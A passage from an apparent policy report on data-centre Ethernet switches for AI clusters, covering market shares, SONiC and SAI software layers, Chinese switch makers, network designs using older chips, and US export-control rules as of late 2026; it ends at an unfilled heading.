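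The annual total fits this explanation. The four quarters as first published add up to about $34.4 billion, but IDC's *Ethernet switch market size and growth* (2026) gives $32.5 billion for 2025. The $1.9 billion gap is almost exactly the sum of the two apparent cuts. IDC may at first have included Nvidia's network cards, as a reader suggested in a comment on The Next Platform's article.

Arista also led in Dell'Oro's separate count during 2025. It led for the fourth quarter in a row in early 2025, according to Lightwave's *Celestica and NVIDIA gain top ranking in Ethernet data center switch market*, and was still ahead in the third quarter (Dell'Oro Group, 2025). Nvidia therefore probably took the lead for the first time in 2026, and the 25.9% figure is best ignored.

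### Counting the same boxes by chip designer

The sales in both rankings need to be credited to the company that designed the chip, not the one that sold the switch, to show how many independent suppliers a buyer has.

By a rough calculation from IDC's figures for the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia, Arista, Cisco and HPE together have about 63% of the data-centre switch market, leaving 37% for everyone else. Data centres accounted for 39.5% of Cisco's $4.5 billion in switch sales, or about $1.8 billion. The same calculation gives HPE about $0.3 billion. Huawei, which designs its own chips, would account for about 7 percentage points of the remaining 37% if it made four-fifths of its switch sales in data centres, as The Next Platform guessed in 2025.

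The remaining 30% belongs mostly to contract manufacturers and partly to smaller brands. IDC put contract manufacturers' share at 30.2% in late 2025. It has since stopped publishing that figure in its free summaries, and Prickett Morgan now estimates it by assuming the share has stayed roughly steady.

| Seller | Share of data-centre Ethernet switch sales, January to March 2026 | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
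| Nvidia | 21.5% | Nvidia's |
| Arista | 20.7% | Broadcom's |
| Cisco | About 18% | Mostly Cisco's |
| Huawei | Perhaps 7% | Mostly Huawei's |
| HPE | About 3% | Mostly Broadcom's |
| Contract manufacturers and smaller brands | About 30% | Mostly Broadcom's, some from Nvidia, Marvell and others |

If every switch in the last row had a Broadcom chip, Broadcom's chips would be in about 54% of these sales. If only half did, the figure would be about 39%. Either way, Broadcom is well ahead of Nvidia, though it sells almost no switches itself. Its share of switches is probably higher than its share of sales, because a white-box switch usually costs less than a brand-name one with the same chip. Some cloud companies also buy the chips directly and supply them to the factory, so the factory's revenue may not include the chip, which is the most expensive part.

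Broadcom's lead is probably wider in AI clusters. Nvidia and Celestica together had nearly half of Ethernet sales for AI clusters in late 2025, according to Dell'Oro Group. Suppose each still has a little under a quarter, and Arista has about the same once its deferred revenue is counted. If nearly all of Celestica's boxes use Broadcom chips, Celestica and Arista together sell about twice as much Broadcom-based equipment as Nvidia sells of its own.

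Arista, Celestica, HPE, Micas Networks and DriveNets all sell or are preparing top-speed switches that use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip. They compete on price, software and delivery, but a rule on Broadcom or a shortage of its chips would affect all five. A rule on Arista alone would achieve very little, because a customer Arista turned away could order a Celestica switch with the same chip, though it might have to wait. Lightwave's *Ethernet broadens its lead in AI back-end networks* reports that Celestica's revenue grew 62% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and that it was due to start large-scale production of its fastest switches in the second half.

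### What SONiC consists of

When a switch starts up, the box maker's firmware runs a *boot loader*, which loads SONiC. SONiC is built on Debian, a widely used version of Linux. Separate programs running on Linux, most of them open source, handle routing, monitoring, power supplies and fans.

Suppose that an operator connects a new rack. Its addresses reach the switch chip in four steps:

1. A routing program learns from a neighbouring switch which addresses are in the rack and which port leads to them.
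2. SONiC records the route in a shared database.
3. Another program reads the database and turns the route into a standard instruction.
4. The chip maker's library and driver write the route into the chip's tables.

The standard instruction in the third step comes from the *Switch Abstraction Interface* (SAI), a published list of commands for tasks such as adding a route, blocking a kind of packet or reading a counter. Each chip maker writes a library that implements these commands, so SONiC can run on chips from several makers. Without SAI, an operator that changed chips would have to rewrite much more of its software.

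The open code mostly stops at the library, which Broadcom normally supplies without source code. A government could place a limit in any of these layers, but the effect would depend heavily on which one it chose.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who could remove a limit there |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware and boot loader | The box maker, partly from open-source code | The owner, unless the maker has locked them |
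| Linux and SONiC's own programs | Open-source contributors and often the owner | Any owner |
| SAI | An industry group that includes chip makers and their customers | Any owner or chip maker, because SAI is only a list of commands |
| The chip maker's library | The chip maker | The chip maker and companies with the source code, and other owners if an older version still works |
| The chip's firmware and circuits | The chip maker | Only the chip maker, if the chip rejects unsigned and outdated firmware |

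SAI would be more useful for monitoring than for limits. If the group that maintains it added a standard command, such as one for recording which ports exchange the most data, inspectors could collect the same record from switches with different chips. Each chip maker would still have to support the command, and the switch's owner would have to run it honestly.

### Why a limit in the operating system needs a willing owner

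If a government persuaded the SONiC project to add a check that stopped a switch from carrying traffic between more than 16 racks without a licence, an owner who objected could download the source code, delete the check, and build and install a new version. The project would have no way of knowing, since anyone can make such changes under SONiC's open-source licences. Companies such as Microsoft already build their own versions.

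The owner might not even have to change SONiC. On switches with Broadcom chips, an administrator can bypass the check with a diagnostic program that writes directly to the chip's tables. The owner could also keep an older version of SONiC or install another operating system. Someone would probably publish a version without the check, because the project has contributors in several countries, including the Chinese cloud company Alibaba.

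A limit like this could still be useful if the owner wants to comply or fears the penalty. It could stop an engineer from exceeding a licensed size by mistake, and an employee acting alone would have to get a modified version of the software past colleagues.

It could also bind the owner's customers. Many AI developers rent processors from a cloud company and have no access to its switches. If the cloud company agreed to keep a customer below a certain number of processors, the software on its switches could block traffic between that customer's machines and any others, and the customer couldn't remove the block. The government would then have to trust a fairly small number of cloud companies, which is easier than trusting all their customers. This wouldn't constrain a developer that owns its cluster.

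### How much signed boot and closed code change this

Although SONiC is open, the owner of a switch that runs it doesn't control everything. The switch maker can lock the firmware, and the chip maker can keep the chip's library closed. Either step could make a limit last longer, but the effect depends on who holds the keys and what the limited part can detect.

*Signed boot* extends the signature check used for firmware to the operating system. The firmware checks the boot loader before starting it, and the boot loader does the same for Linux. Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides which versions the switch will start.

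On a brand-name switch, the vendor may hold the signing key, and the owner can then install only software the vendor has approved. But signed boot exists mainly to protect owners from intruders, and SONiC lets an owner sign its own versions. A cloud company that designs its own switches can put its own key in the firmware. Signed boot then strengthens the company's control, because nobody else can install software on the switch.

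Even a vendor's key gives limited protection against an owner with physical possession of the switch and full administrator access. In 2019 the security company Red Balloon Security showed that an attacker with administrator access could disable the hardware check behind signed boot in many Cisco products. Cisco released fixes, but an owner who wanted to exploit such a flaw could choose not to install them.

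The small computer in many switches is also on its own plug-in card. An owner could replace the card with one that runs unsigned software, because an ordinary switch chip takes instructions from whichever computer is connected to it. This would take skilled engineers, and the owner would have to do it on every switch. A cluster of 131,072 processors has 3,072 switches in the earlier four-plane design, so the cost would be small compared with that of the processors. To prevent owners from replacing the card this way, the chip itself would have to check which computer is sending it instructions.

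A limit in Broadcom's closed library would be harder to remove than one in SONiC, because rebuilding SONiC would not affect it. The owner of a chip already on sale could go back to an older version of the library, but for a new chip Broadcom could include the limit from the first version. Companies with the library's source code could still remove the limit, and they include some of the large customers that a government would most want to cover.

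The library also has too little information to enforce a cap on cluster size. In the two-tier network of 131,072 endpoints described earlier, each lower switch serves 256 endpoints and needs one table entry for each, plus one that sends all other traffic to the upper switches. A lower switch in a network a quarter of the size would need the same entries, so any limit on a lower switch's entries that allowed the smaller network would also allow the larger one.

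An upper switch has access to more information, since it has a port for every lower switch. Broadcom could limit how many of those ports work, but that would only lower the chip's radix, and an owner could compensate by buying more switches and adding a third tier.

Signed boot and closed code therefore give makers control over ordinary customers, who run the vendor's software as delivered and have little reason to bypass these restrictions. Makers have much less control over a company that designs its own switches, holds its own keys and may have the library's source code. A vendor that locked its switches more tightly would also risk losing large customers to white-box makers.

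Signatures may be more useful for showing an inspector what software a switch runs than for restricting its owner. Many switches contain a security chip that can record a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of each piece of software as it starts, and then sign the list. An inspector could compare the list with the fingerprints of an approved version of SONiC. Because SONiC's code is open, the inspector can read it and, if the build process gives identical results each time, produce the approved version independently. The inspector would have to trust Broadcom about what the closed library does, but could confirm that the switch was running the file Broadcom had released.

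The owner could cheat by replacing the plug-in computer after the inspection, so the inspector would also need seals on the boxes or repeat visits. The owner could also refuse to take part, but the inspector would know. By contrast, an owner can delete a limit from SONiC without anyone outside the data centre finding out.

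## Chinese switch makers Huawei, ZTE and Centec

A single American rule could cover Nvidia, Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco. If all four refused a buyer, it would most likely turn to China, where Huawei, ZTE and Centec sell switches or switch chips about one or two generations behind the American ones. If the Chinese companies can supply enough, an American refusal would make a Chinese cluster more expensive but would not stop it.

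### Huawei

Huawei (2026) announced a liquid-cooled switch in March with 128 ports of 400 gigabits per second, a total of 51.2 Tbps, and described it as commercial. Huawei had first shown the switch the previous September, along with a model with 128 ports of 800 gigabits per second, according to Converge Digest's *Huawei Launches Xinghe AI Fabric, 128×800GE Switch* (2025). Huawei has not published shipment figures for either switch.

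The larger switch has the same 102.4 Tbps capacity as a Tomahawk 6 chip, but Huawei may not have a chip that fast. Engineers can build a switch of that capacity from six 51.2 Tbps chips, and the 51.2 Tbps switch could likewise contain six 25.6 Tbps chips. Huawei's announcements don't name the chip in either switch.

The designer is probably HiSilicon, Huawei's own chip division, which designs its switch and router chips according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The foundry is harder to identify. The Next Platform reported in mid-2025 that HiSilicon had been limited to the Chinese foundry SMIC since 2020, and that SMIC could not get past 7 nanometres. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) found that SMIC had made a Huawei phone chip on a newer process that comes close to 5 nanometres. Broadcom used a 7-nanometre process for its 25.6 Tbps chip and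 a 5-nanometre one for its 51.2 Tbps chip, so SMIC could plausibly make a 51.2 Tbps chip by now.

Making an advanced switch chip at SMIC would be expensive. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print very fine patterns in one exposure, so it has to expose the same layer several times with older equipment. SemiAnalysis notes that each further advance made this way adds cost and risk.

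Huawei may also have silicon from TSMC. Zafar reports in *Huawei’s Latest Datacenter Chip Continues To Use 5 Year Old Technology* that the memory cells in a recent Huawei server processor appear to come from TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Huawei's supply of switch chips will run out if they come from an old stock of TSMC silicon, but if SMIC makes them, it can keep making more.

### ZTE

ZTE, also based in Shenzhen, sells AI switches with capacities from 12.8 to 460.8 Tbps. ZTE's half-year report, *二〇二六年半年度报告* (2026), says telecoms, internet and power companies already use them commercially, in clusters of up to tens of thousands of processors. The largest are probably chassis switches, which combine many chips in one cabinet, so their capacities are a poor guide to the speed of any one chip.

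ZTE designs switch chips and has shipped them to customers, but it doesn't say which of its AI switches contain them or who manufactures them. The best public indication of their speed is ZTE's brochure for optical transport equipment, *以光筑底 构建金融数据中心互联坚实底座*, which lists switching chips of 8.8 and 20 Tbps and plans for one above 40 Tbps. Those chips do a different job from the ones in AI switches, so ZTE's 51.2 Tbps switch could contain one ZTE chip, several slower ZTE chips or another company's chip. ZTE also supplies white-box switches to a leading Chinese internet company, and a white-box customer may well choose a Broadcom chip.

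### Centec

Centec, based in Suzhou, is China's closest equivalent to Broadcom because it sells merchant silicon. Its fastest chips on sale have capacities of 12.8 and 25.6 Tbps. In June 2026, telecoms carriers and some cloud companies were still testing its top chips, according to securities analyst 张's *以太网交换芯片国产替代先锋，Scaleup超节点需求正在爆发* (2026). By September, customers had spent more than a year designing products around the two chips and were starting to use them, according to 东方财富网's *盛科通信：12.8T及25.6T高端交换芯片进入客户应用阶段 E781-64C交换机获进网许可* (2026). In July, Centec showed a prototype of a 51.2 Tbps chip with built-in optical parts.

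Centec doesn't name its foundry either. Since March 2023 it has been on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology. Centec lists delays in moving to Chinese manufacturing processes, and a shortage of capacity on them, among the risks to its business. This suggests it is moving production to China or expects to.

| | Huawei | ZTE | Centec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest relevant product | 102.4 Tbps box shown, 51.2 Tbps box described as commercial | 51.2 Tbps, and larger models up to 460.8 Tbps | 25.6 Tbps chip |
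| Chip designer | Probably HiSilicon | ZTE for at least some products | Centec |
| Foundry | Undisclosed, probably SMIC | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Status in late 2026 | On sale, volume unknown | In commercial use, volume unknown | Early use by customers, with a 51.2 Tbps prototype |

### What the makers control after the sale

Huawei supplies management software that can set up the network automatically, spread traffic across it and show where packets are lost or delayed. Huawei could withhold updates and support, much as Cisco could. ZTE advertises its AI network as "decoupled", meaning buyers can combine parts from different suppliers, so ZTE probably has less control over them. Centec, like Broadcom, reaches most data centres indirectly, through companies that build switches with its chips.

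China's government is in the best position to use this control. State-owned companies in the China Electronics group together own about 30% of Centec, and many of the buyers are state-owned too. The government could probably get a record of every large switch order from these three makers. The United States would have to rely on intelligence, or on an agreement by China to share those records.

### How much Chinese buyers still import

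Chinese cloud companies have long bought American switch chips. Alibaba and Tencent were among the customers for Broadcom's 25.6 Tbps Tomahawk 4, which came out in 2019. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, over InfiniBand, whose switches come mostly from Nvidia. The Next Platform reported that by mid-2025, cloud companies in the United States and China had tested a version of Broadcom's 51.2 Tbps chip with optical parts in the package.

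More recent purchases show a shift towards Chinese suppliers, though the clearest evidence comes from China Mobile, a state-owned carrier. In March 2026 it held its first central purchase of Ethernet switches for AI clusters. 张 reports that 73.2% of the switches were to be based on Chinese-controlled technology, including some with a capacity of 51.2 Tbps. About a quarter of the purchase remained open to foreign chips.

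In the autumn, China Mobile sought 20,480 AI processors and 448 Ethernet switches for roughly 11.6 billion yuan. 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026) reports that all five shortlisted bidders build systems around Chinese processors, so the switches are probably Chinese too. The bidders have to deliver within 30 days, which suggests they don't expect much trouble getting switches.

Private companies are preparing as well. In March 2026 Alibaba's cloud business introduced a 102.4 Tbps switch that uses four Chinese 25.6 Tbps chips. But Centec's *盛科通信向特定对象发行股票证券募集说明书（申报稿）* (2026), a share prospectus from November, acknowledges that foreign companies still dominate the world market for high-end switch chips. Chinese cloud companies don't publish how many of their switches contain American chips. Broadcom's deliveries to China don't show the number either, since many are for Western customers.

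Chinese makers are also behind on port speed. The fastest ports in Huawei's announcements run at 800 Gbps, half the speed of the 1.6 Tbps ports shipping in large numbers worldwide.

### Connecting 32,768 processors without the newest chip

Suppose a Chinese company wants to connect 32,768 processors at 400 gigabits per second each, and can't buy a 102.4 Tbps chip. That chip would have 256 ports of 400 gigabits, so two tiers would be enough:

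- lower tier: 32,768 / 128 = 256 switches
- upper tier: 128 switches
- total: 384 switches

A 51.2 Tbps chip has only 128 such ports. Two tiers of those could connect 8,192 processors, so the company needs a third tier:

- lower tier: 32,768 / 64 = 512 switches
- middle tier: 512 switches
- top tier: 256 switches
- total: 1,280 switches

The older chip therefore requires 896 more switches, or 3.3 times as many in all.

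If every switch port needs an optical transceiver, the larger network has 163,840 of them (1,280 × 128) and the smaller one has 98,304 (384 × 256). The larger network therefore has 65,536 more, or about 1.7 times as many, the same ratio that The Next Platform gives for a larger cluster. Each extra transceiver can fail and interrupt a training run. The company would also have to install another 32,768 cables between switches.

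**Power.** Broadcom's Peter Del Vecchio told The Next Platform that optical parts use about 70% of a network's power. If each transceiver uses 10 watts, the two-tier network needs about 1.4 megawatts and the three-tier network needs about twice that. The processors' racks would use about 55 megawatts, at 120 kilowatts for every 72 processors, so the third tier would raise the cluster's power use by less than 3%. Chips made on an older process could make the increase somewhat larger. SemiAnalysis argues that China has plenty of electricity for AI but is short of silicon.

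Using slower switches instead of fast ones would add between 3% and 9% to the price of a cluster with 32,768 processors. At the price of China Mobile's autumn purchase, the processors with their switches and storage would cost about 18.6 billion yuan, or roughly $2.6 billion. 张 cites an estimate that switches make up about 3.5% of the cost of a cluster with 10,000 Nvidia processors. Assuming the 384 fast switches would cost the same share here, replacing them with 1,280 slower ones would add about 430 million yuan if each slower switch costs half as much as a fast one, or about 1.5 billion if scarcity makes the prices equal. The extra transceivers, at 3,000 yuan each, would add another 200 million.

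A packet crossing the larger network passes through up to five switches instead of three. Araujo and colleagues' measurements imply a delay of about 0.7 microseconds per switch, so the longest trips would take about 1.4 microseconds more. That makes little difference to the large gradient transfers in training, which take milliseconds. It would matter more for the short, frequent messages sent when running a model, but engineers try to keep most of those on the scale-up network.

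None of these costs would stop a company that can afford 32,768 processors. The company could also lower them by using several parallel planes instead of a third tier. A 51.2 Tbps chip can offer 256 ports of 200 gigabits per second, if its maker supports that division. A network of 384 switches in two tiers can then give every processor 200 gigabits per second, and a second copy of the network raises this to 400.

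Alibaba's switch applies the same idea to even older chips. According to 张, its four chips serve a network with several planes. If each 25.6 Tbps chip can be split into 256 ports of 100 gigabits, four planes can connect all 32,768 processors at 400 gigabits each. At four chips per box, the company would need 384 boxes, the same number as with the newest American chip.

| Switch chip | Ports per chip | Tiers | Planes | Switch chips | Total switching capacity compared with the first row |
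|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102.4 Tbps | 256 of 400 Gbps | 2 | 1 | 384 | 1 |
| 51.2 Tbps | 128 of 400 Gbps | 3 | 1 | 1,280 | 1.7 times |
| 51.2 Tbps | 256 of 200 Gbps | 2 | 2 | 768 | 1 |
| 25.6 Tbps | 256 of 100 Gbps | 2 | 4 | 1,536 | 1 |

The designs with several planes need network cards that can spread packets across all the planes. They also need more separate connections, though not more total optical capacity. OpenAI and Microsoft already run networks of this kind, but it is not clear whether anyone has built one this large from Chinese chips.

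### Would a restriction slow China or protect its switch makers?

Restricting foreign switches could slow China's AI buildup because its factories have limited capacity for advanced chips, and every large switch chip SMIC makes uses capacity that could go to an AI processor. The three-tier network needs 1,280 switch chips for 32,768 processors, or about one for every 26. If a switch chip takes as much capacity as a processor, replacing imported scale-out switches would use capacity equal to about 4% of the processors. The share would be higher if Huawei's 51.2 Tbps box contains several chips, or if switch chips are faulty more often than processors.

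Scale-up networks could use much more switch capacity than scale-out networks. 中财网's *盛科通信5.75亿大单落地 51.2T芯片与超节点双重爆发* (2026) cites a broker's estimate that large Chinese scale-up systems have one switch chip for every four to eight processors. At that ratio, 32,768 processors need between 4,096 and 8,192 scale-up switch chips. A restriction that covered these chips would therefore hurt China more than one that covered only scale-out switches. But Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 already connects 384 processors in a scale-up system without Western switches, so the restriction would mostly affect companies whose systems depend on foreign scale-up chips.

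The case against a restriction is that it would give Chinese makers the customers they lack. Centec lost about 150 million yuan in 2025 because it spends heavily on developing chips that few customers buy yet. It says its high-end products still need more customers and uses, and that it has a narrower range of compatible products than foreign leaders. A cloud company that can buy Broadcom's chip has little reason to spend a year testing Centec's. If it couldn't buy Broadcom's, it would have to do that testing, and Centec would gain revenue and experience.

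This may already be happening. Centec's revenue grew by only about 11% in total between 2023 and 2025, but in the first nine months of 2026 it reached 1.14 billion yuan, almost as much as in all of 2025. In August Centec announced a contract worth more than 575 million yuan with a distributor controlled by one of its major shareholders. It now plans to raise up to 4.8 billion yuan, about two-thirds of it for its next generation of switch chips. The Entity List did not prevent this growth, though Centec warns that tighter restrictions could disrupt its suppliers.

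Centec's nine-month revenue was about $160 million, a small fraction of Broadcom's networking revenue in one quarter. Centec is still too small to replace American suppliers across China quickly, and Huawei's output is unknown. China has also created a protected market on its own, through purchases like China Mobile's. An American restriction would mainly extend that protection to private cloud companies, which have had more freedom to buy whatever works best.

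Both arguments are right, but the benefit to Chinese makers would probably last longer than the harm to Chinese clusters. A sudden restriction could delay some projects by months while buyers tested new switches, and it would divert a little factory capacity from processors. Buyers could reduce these effects by stockpiling, since 384 switch chips are enough for a cluster of 32,768 processors. Once Chinese makers had reliable 51.2 Tbps chips and experienced customers, lifting the restriction would not undo their progress.

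A switch restriction also adds less when the United States already limits sales of AI processors, because a country short of processors needs fewer switches to connect them. Chinese companies are still planning very large clusters. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Sugon showed what China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called the country's first domestically produced cluster of 100,000 processors. As such companies move to Chinese switches, American switch makers' sales records will reveal less about the clusters being built in China.

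## United States export rules on interconnects and switches

The United States has never written an export rule specifically for AI network switches, but it once used connection speed to help decide which AI chips to restrict. For about a year from October 2022, BIS restricted an AI chip only if it could both calculate and exchange data fast. Nvidia responded with chips that exchanged data more slowly, and BIS dropped the data-exchange test. Switches stayed under older export-control entries, which mostly allowed exports to China without a licence.

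### The 600-gigabyte test

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each kind of controlled product has an entry with a code. The October 2022 rule added entry 3A090 for advanced chips. A chip fell under it only if it met both of these tests:

- a computing score of at least 4,800, which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number
- a transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions and all the chip's connections except those to volatile memory

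ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes that the entry required a licence only for China, and that BIS would normally refuse it.

BIS seems to have set the thresholds with Nvidia's A100 in mind. That chip performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with the same computing scores as the A100 and H100 but slower links.

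| Chip | Computing score | NVLink bandwidth | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No licence | Licence needed |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 GB/s | No licence | Licence needed |

The transfer rate also included the chip's connection to the rest of the server, which added 64 gigabytes per second on the A800 and 128 on the H800. This brought the totals to 464 and 528, both below 600.

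The rule covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could avoid it by falling short on either one. Getting the H100's score below 4,800 would have meant cutting its computing power by about 70%. Slowing its links reduced performance much less. In the earlier Llama example, each processor had to send 470 megabytes within two milliseconds. An H800, which can send 200 gigabytes per second in one direction, would take 2.35 milliseconds, compared with about one for an H100.

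Engineers could also avoid some of that traffic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and avoided tensor parallelism because the slower links made it inefficient. The rule did not affect the InfiniBand network between DeepSeek's servers.

BIS more or less conceded that it had overrated link speed as a chokepoint. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that replaced the first one, explains that the agency had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. In a separate summary, BIS gave public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of the first rule as reasons for removing "interconnect bandwidth". (One reply to a commenter in the 2023 rule says that BIS kept the transfer-rate test, but the new text of 3A090 doesn't contain it.)

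Since then, a score of 4,800 has been enough on its own. BIS also added a second test, *performance density*, the computing score divided by the area of the silicon. A chip with a score of only 1,600 now falls in the strictest tier if its density is at least 5.92. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the aim was to stop buyers from combining smaller chips to get similar performance.

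The link test had separated data-centre chips from gaming chips, which can calculate quickly but have slow connections. Without it, the new rule also covered Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card that scores above 4,800. BIS had to create an exception for such chips, under which the exporter notifies BIS before shipping to China and waits up to 25 days for an objection.

Nvidia's workaround shows that a limit of 400 gigabytes per second was tolerable for training. A much lower limit might have hurt training more, especially where it relies on tensor parallelism. But BIS would have had to keep lowering the limit as engineers adapted, and limiting each chip's links would still not have limited the size of the cluster.

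### Where a switch belongs on the control list

A 102.4 Tbps switch chip moves 25,600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, or about 43 times the old threshold. It never came under 3A090's restrictions because it does very little computing.

The 2022 definition of computing included operations that manipulate bits, and one commenter asked whether it could cover a component for a router or switch. BIS replied that it had not intended the controls to apply to telecommunications equipment or parts designed for such equipment, and that it "would not classify a router or switch in Category 4", the part of the control list for computers.

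That answer matters because two entries in Category 4 could otherwise apply. The stricter one, 4A003.g, covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external connections faster than 2 gigabytes per second per link. Even the slowest port on a current AI switch is many times faster than that, and a 1.6 Tbps port carries 200 gigabytes per second, a hundred times the limit.

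| Entry | What it covers | Does it cover a 102.4 Tbps Ethernet switch? | Licence for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A090 | Computers and components containing a restricted AI chip | No | Yes |
| 4A003.g | Equipment for combining computers, over 2 GB/s per link | Probably not, given BIS's answer | Yes |
| 4A994.j | Similar equipment, over 80 MB/s | Probably not, for the same reason | Not normally |
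| 5A991 | Ordinary telecommunications equipment, including packet switches | Yes, if it has no controlled encryption | Not normally |
| 5A002 | Networking equipment with controlled encryption | Yes, for some models | Yes, but an exception often applies |

A maker of Ethernet switches can therefore look mainly at the last two rows. The encryption entry exempts a switch that uses encryption only to manage the device, so many AI switches remain in 5A991. A switch that can encrypt the traffic passing through it, as those with Broadcom's Jericho 4 can, is more likely to fall under 5A002. The maker can often sell such a switch to a private Chinese company under an exception for encryption products, after submitting technical details to BIS. Sales to government customers face tighter conditions.

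Nvidia's own network products are harder to classify. InfiniBand switches exist largely to make many computers work as one, which is close to the wording of 4A003.g. BIS's reply concerned equipment that exporters would otherwise put in the telecommunications category. NVSwitch also fits the wording of 4A003.g, but the entry excludes "internal interconnection equipment", and Nvidia could argue that a switch inside a rack is internal. If either product came under 4A003.g, exporting it to China would require a licence, because the exception available for exports to other countries under this entry does not apply to China.

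NVSwitch usually ships in a rack full of restricted processors, and the rack needs a licence whether or not the switch itself is restricted. 4A090 would not cover a switch tray shipped separately, because the tray contains no AI processor and the additions that NVSwitch performs give it a score far below 4,800.

### Does a Chinese cloud company's switch need a licence?

A maker shipping a 102.4 Tbps Ethernet switch from the United States to China normally needs no individual licence if the buyer is an unlisted cloud company with an ordinary data centre. It still needs to check that the switch isn't for a military user, because a separate rule covers even 5A991 equipment in that case.

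A switch for a very large AI cluster is a harder case. BIS requires a licence for certain products when the exporter knows they will go into a *supercomputer* in China. The definition covers any system, whoever owns it, with at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 in single precision (32-bit) within 41,600 cubic feet, about 1,200 cubic metres. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. About 1,500 H100s would reach the double-precision threshold and fit in that space.

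BIS has given several hints about whether a switch counts as part of such a machine:

- It described supercomputers as having thousands of cores joined by a fast interconnect "such as Infiniband or Ethernet", which suggests that the switches belong to the system.
- It said that it takes an expansive view of which items people use to develop or produce a supercomputer.
- It agreed that equipment for a supercomputer maker's office network could fall outside the rule if it had no role in building or running the machine.

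BIS contradicts itself on the closest parallel, a standalone storage box. It says that the box is not a component of a computer, then in the next sentence treats it as a component under the rule. The rule also applies only to products in certain entries, including 5A002, so a switch in 5A991 may not be covered. The safest course for a maker who knows it is supplying the main network of a qualifying cluster is to ask BIS before shipping.

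BIS expects exporters to consider the information they receive in the normal course of business, but a maker doesn't have to investigate every customer. China Mobile's autumn tender, for example, paired its switches with AI processors, so any bidder would have known what the switches were for. A maker that sells 400 switches through a distributor may know much less about their use.

Some important clusters could fall below the limits. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, for example, total about 137 petaflops in single precision, and Nvidia had cut the H800's double-precision speed to almost nothing. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strictly BIS applies the rule to commercial AI clusters, because the law normally requires the agency to keep licensing information confidential.

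A switch maker needs a licence to ship nearly anything from the United States to a company on the Entity List, including an ordinary switch. Huawei's cloud business has been on the list since 2020. The requirement applies when any party to the deal is listed, so the maker would also need a licence if an unlisted cloud company bought through a listed distributor.

| Buyer and use | Licence for a switch shipped from the United States |
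|---|---|
| Unlisted company, ordinary data centre in China | Not normally |
| Unlisted company, AI cluster in China large enough to be a supercomputer | Possibly, if the maker knows the use |
| Unlisted company, AI cluster in Malaysia | Not normally |
| Listed company | Yes |

The last row is harder to apply to subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A maker therefore has to check the rule's current status before treating a listed company's subsidiary as unlisted.

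Most switches are made outside the United States. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and factories elsewhere in Asia build many of the boxes. According to BIS, a foreign-made product comes under its rules only if it contains enough controlled American content or meets one of several tests for products made with American technology. An ordinary switch going to an unlisted buyer may meet none of these tests.

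The tests are broader for supercomputers and for certain listed companies that BIS marks with a footnote. For companies with footnote 4, which BIS uses for some supercomputer developers, the rule can cover foreign-made parts for equipment that the company has only ordered. But for other listed companies, a switch built in Taiwan may need no American licence. To license switches effectively, the United States would have to extend one of these tests to cover them, not just add an entry to the list.

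### The 2026 rule on AI chips abroad

Commerce spent part of 2026 preparing new controls on AI chips in foreign data centres. In August, *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* (Tom's Hardware) described a smaller version of the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. On 16 November, BIS announced an interim rule that fits this description, effective 19 November. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule would bring much closer scrutiny of sales to third-party data centres.

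The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs does not cover switches. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it covers products in entry 3A090 other than high-bandwidth memory, products in entry 4A090, products in other entries that contain equally powerful chips, and related software and technology. Exporters need a licence if they know that these will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

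The threshold is a combined computing score of 12 million, equal to only about 760 H100s. Data centres count together if their network lets them share resources and balance workloads as one system. Network connections therefore affect how much computing BIS counts, even though the networking equipment needs no licence. A company might try to stay below the threshold by splitting its computing between sites, and records of its long-distance switch purchases could help an inspector judge whether the sites were really separate.

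The same rule requires licences for AI chips going to Malaysia, Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exclusion for many American-owned buyers. If BIS had included switches, the rule would have affected their supply chain as well as their customers, because Broadcom has a warehouse in Malaysia and Celestica has factories in Malaysia and Thailand. BIS kept an exception for companies that manufacture AI hardware, and switch makers would need a similar one.

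In guidance issued on 31 May, BIS (2026) confirmed that advanced computing products need a licence when they are for a company headquartered in China, wherever the products are going. The entries concerned are again those for AI chips and the computers that contain them (Holland & Knight, 2026). A Chinese cloud company building a data centre in Malaysia would thus need a licence for its processors but could normally buy an Ethernet switch without one.

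American rules also already affect switch chips at the foundry. Under the 2025 due-diligence rule, a foundry may have to presume that a switch chip made on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip. Established American designers can easily overcome this presumption. Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule narrows the ways less trusted designers can do so, depending on where they are based. This could make it harder for a company like Centec to have a new switch chip made in Taiwan.

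### The Chip Security Act

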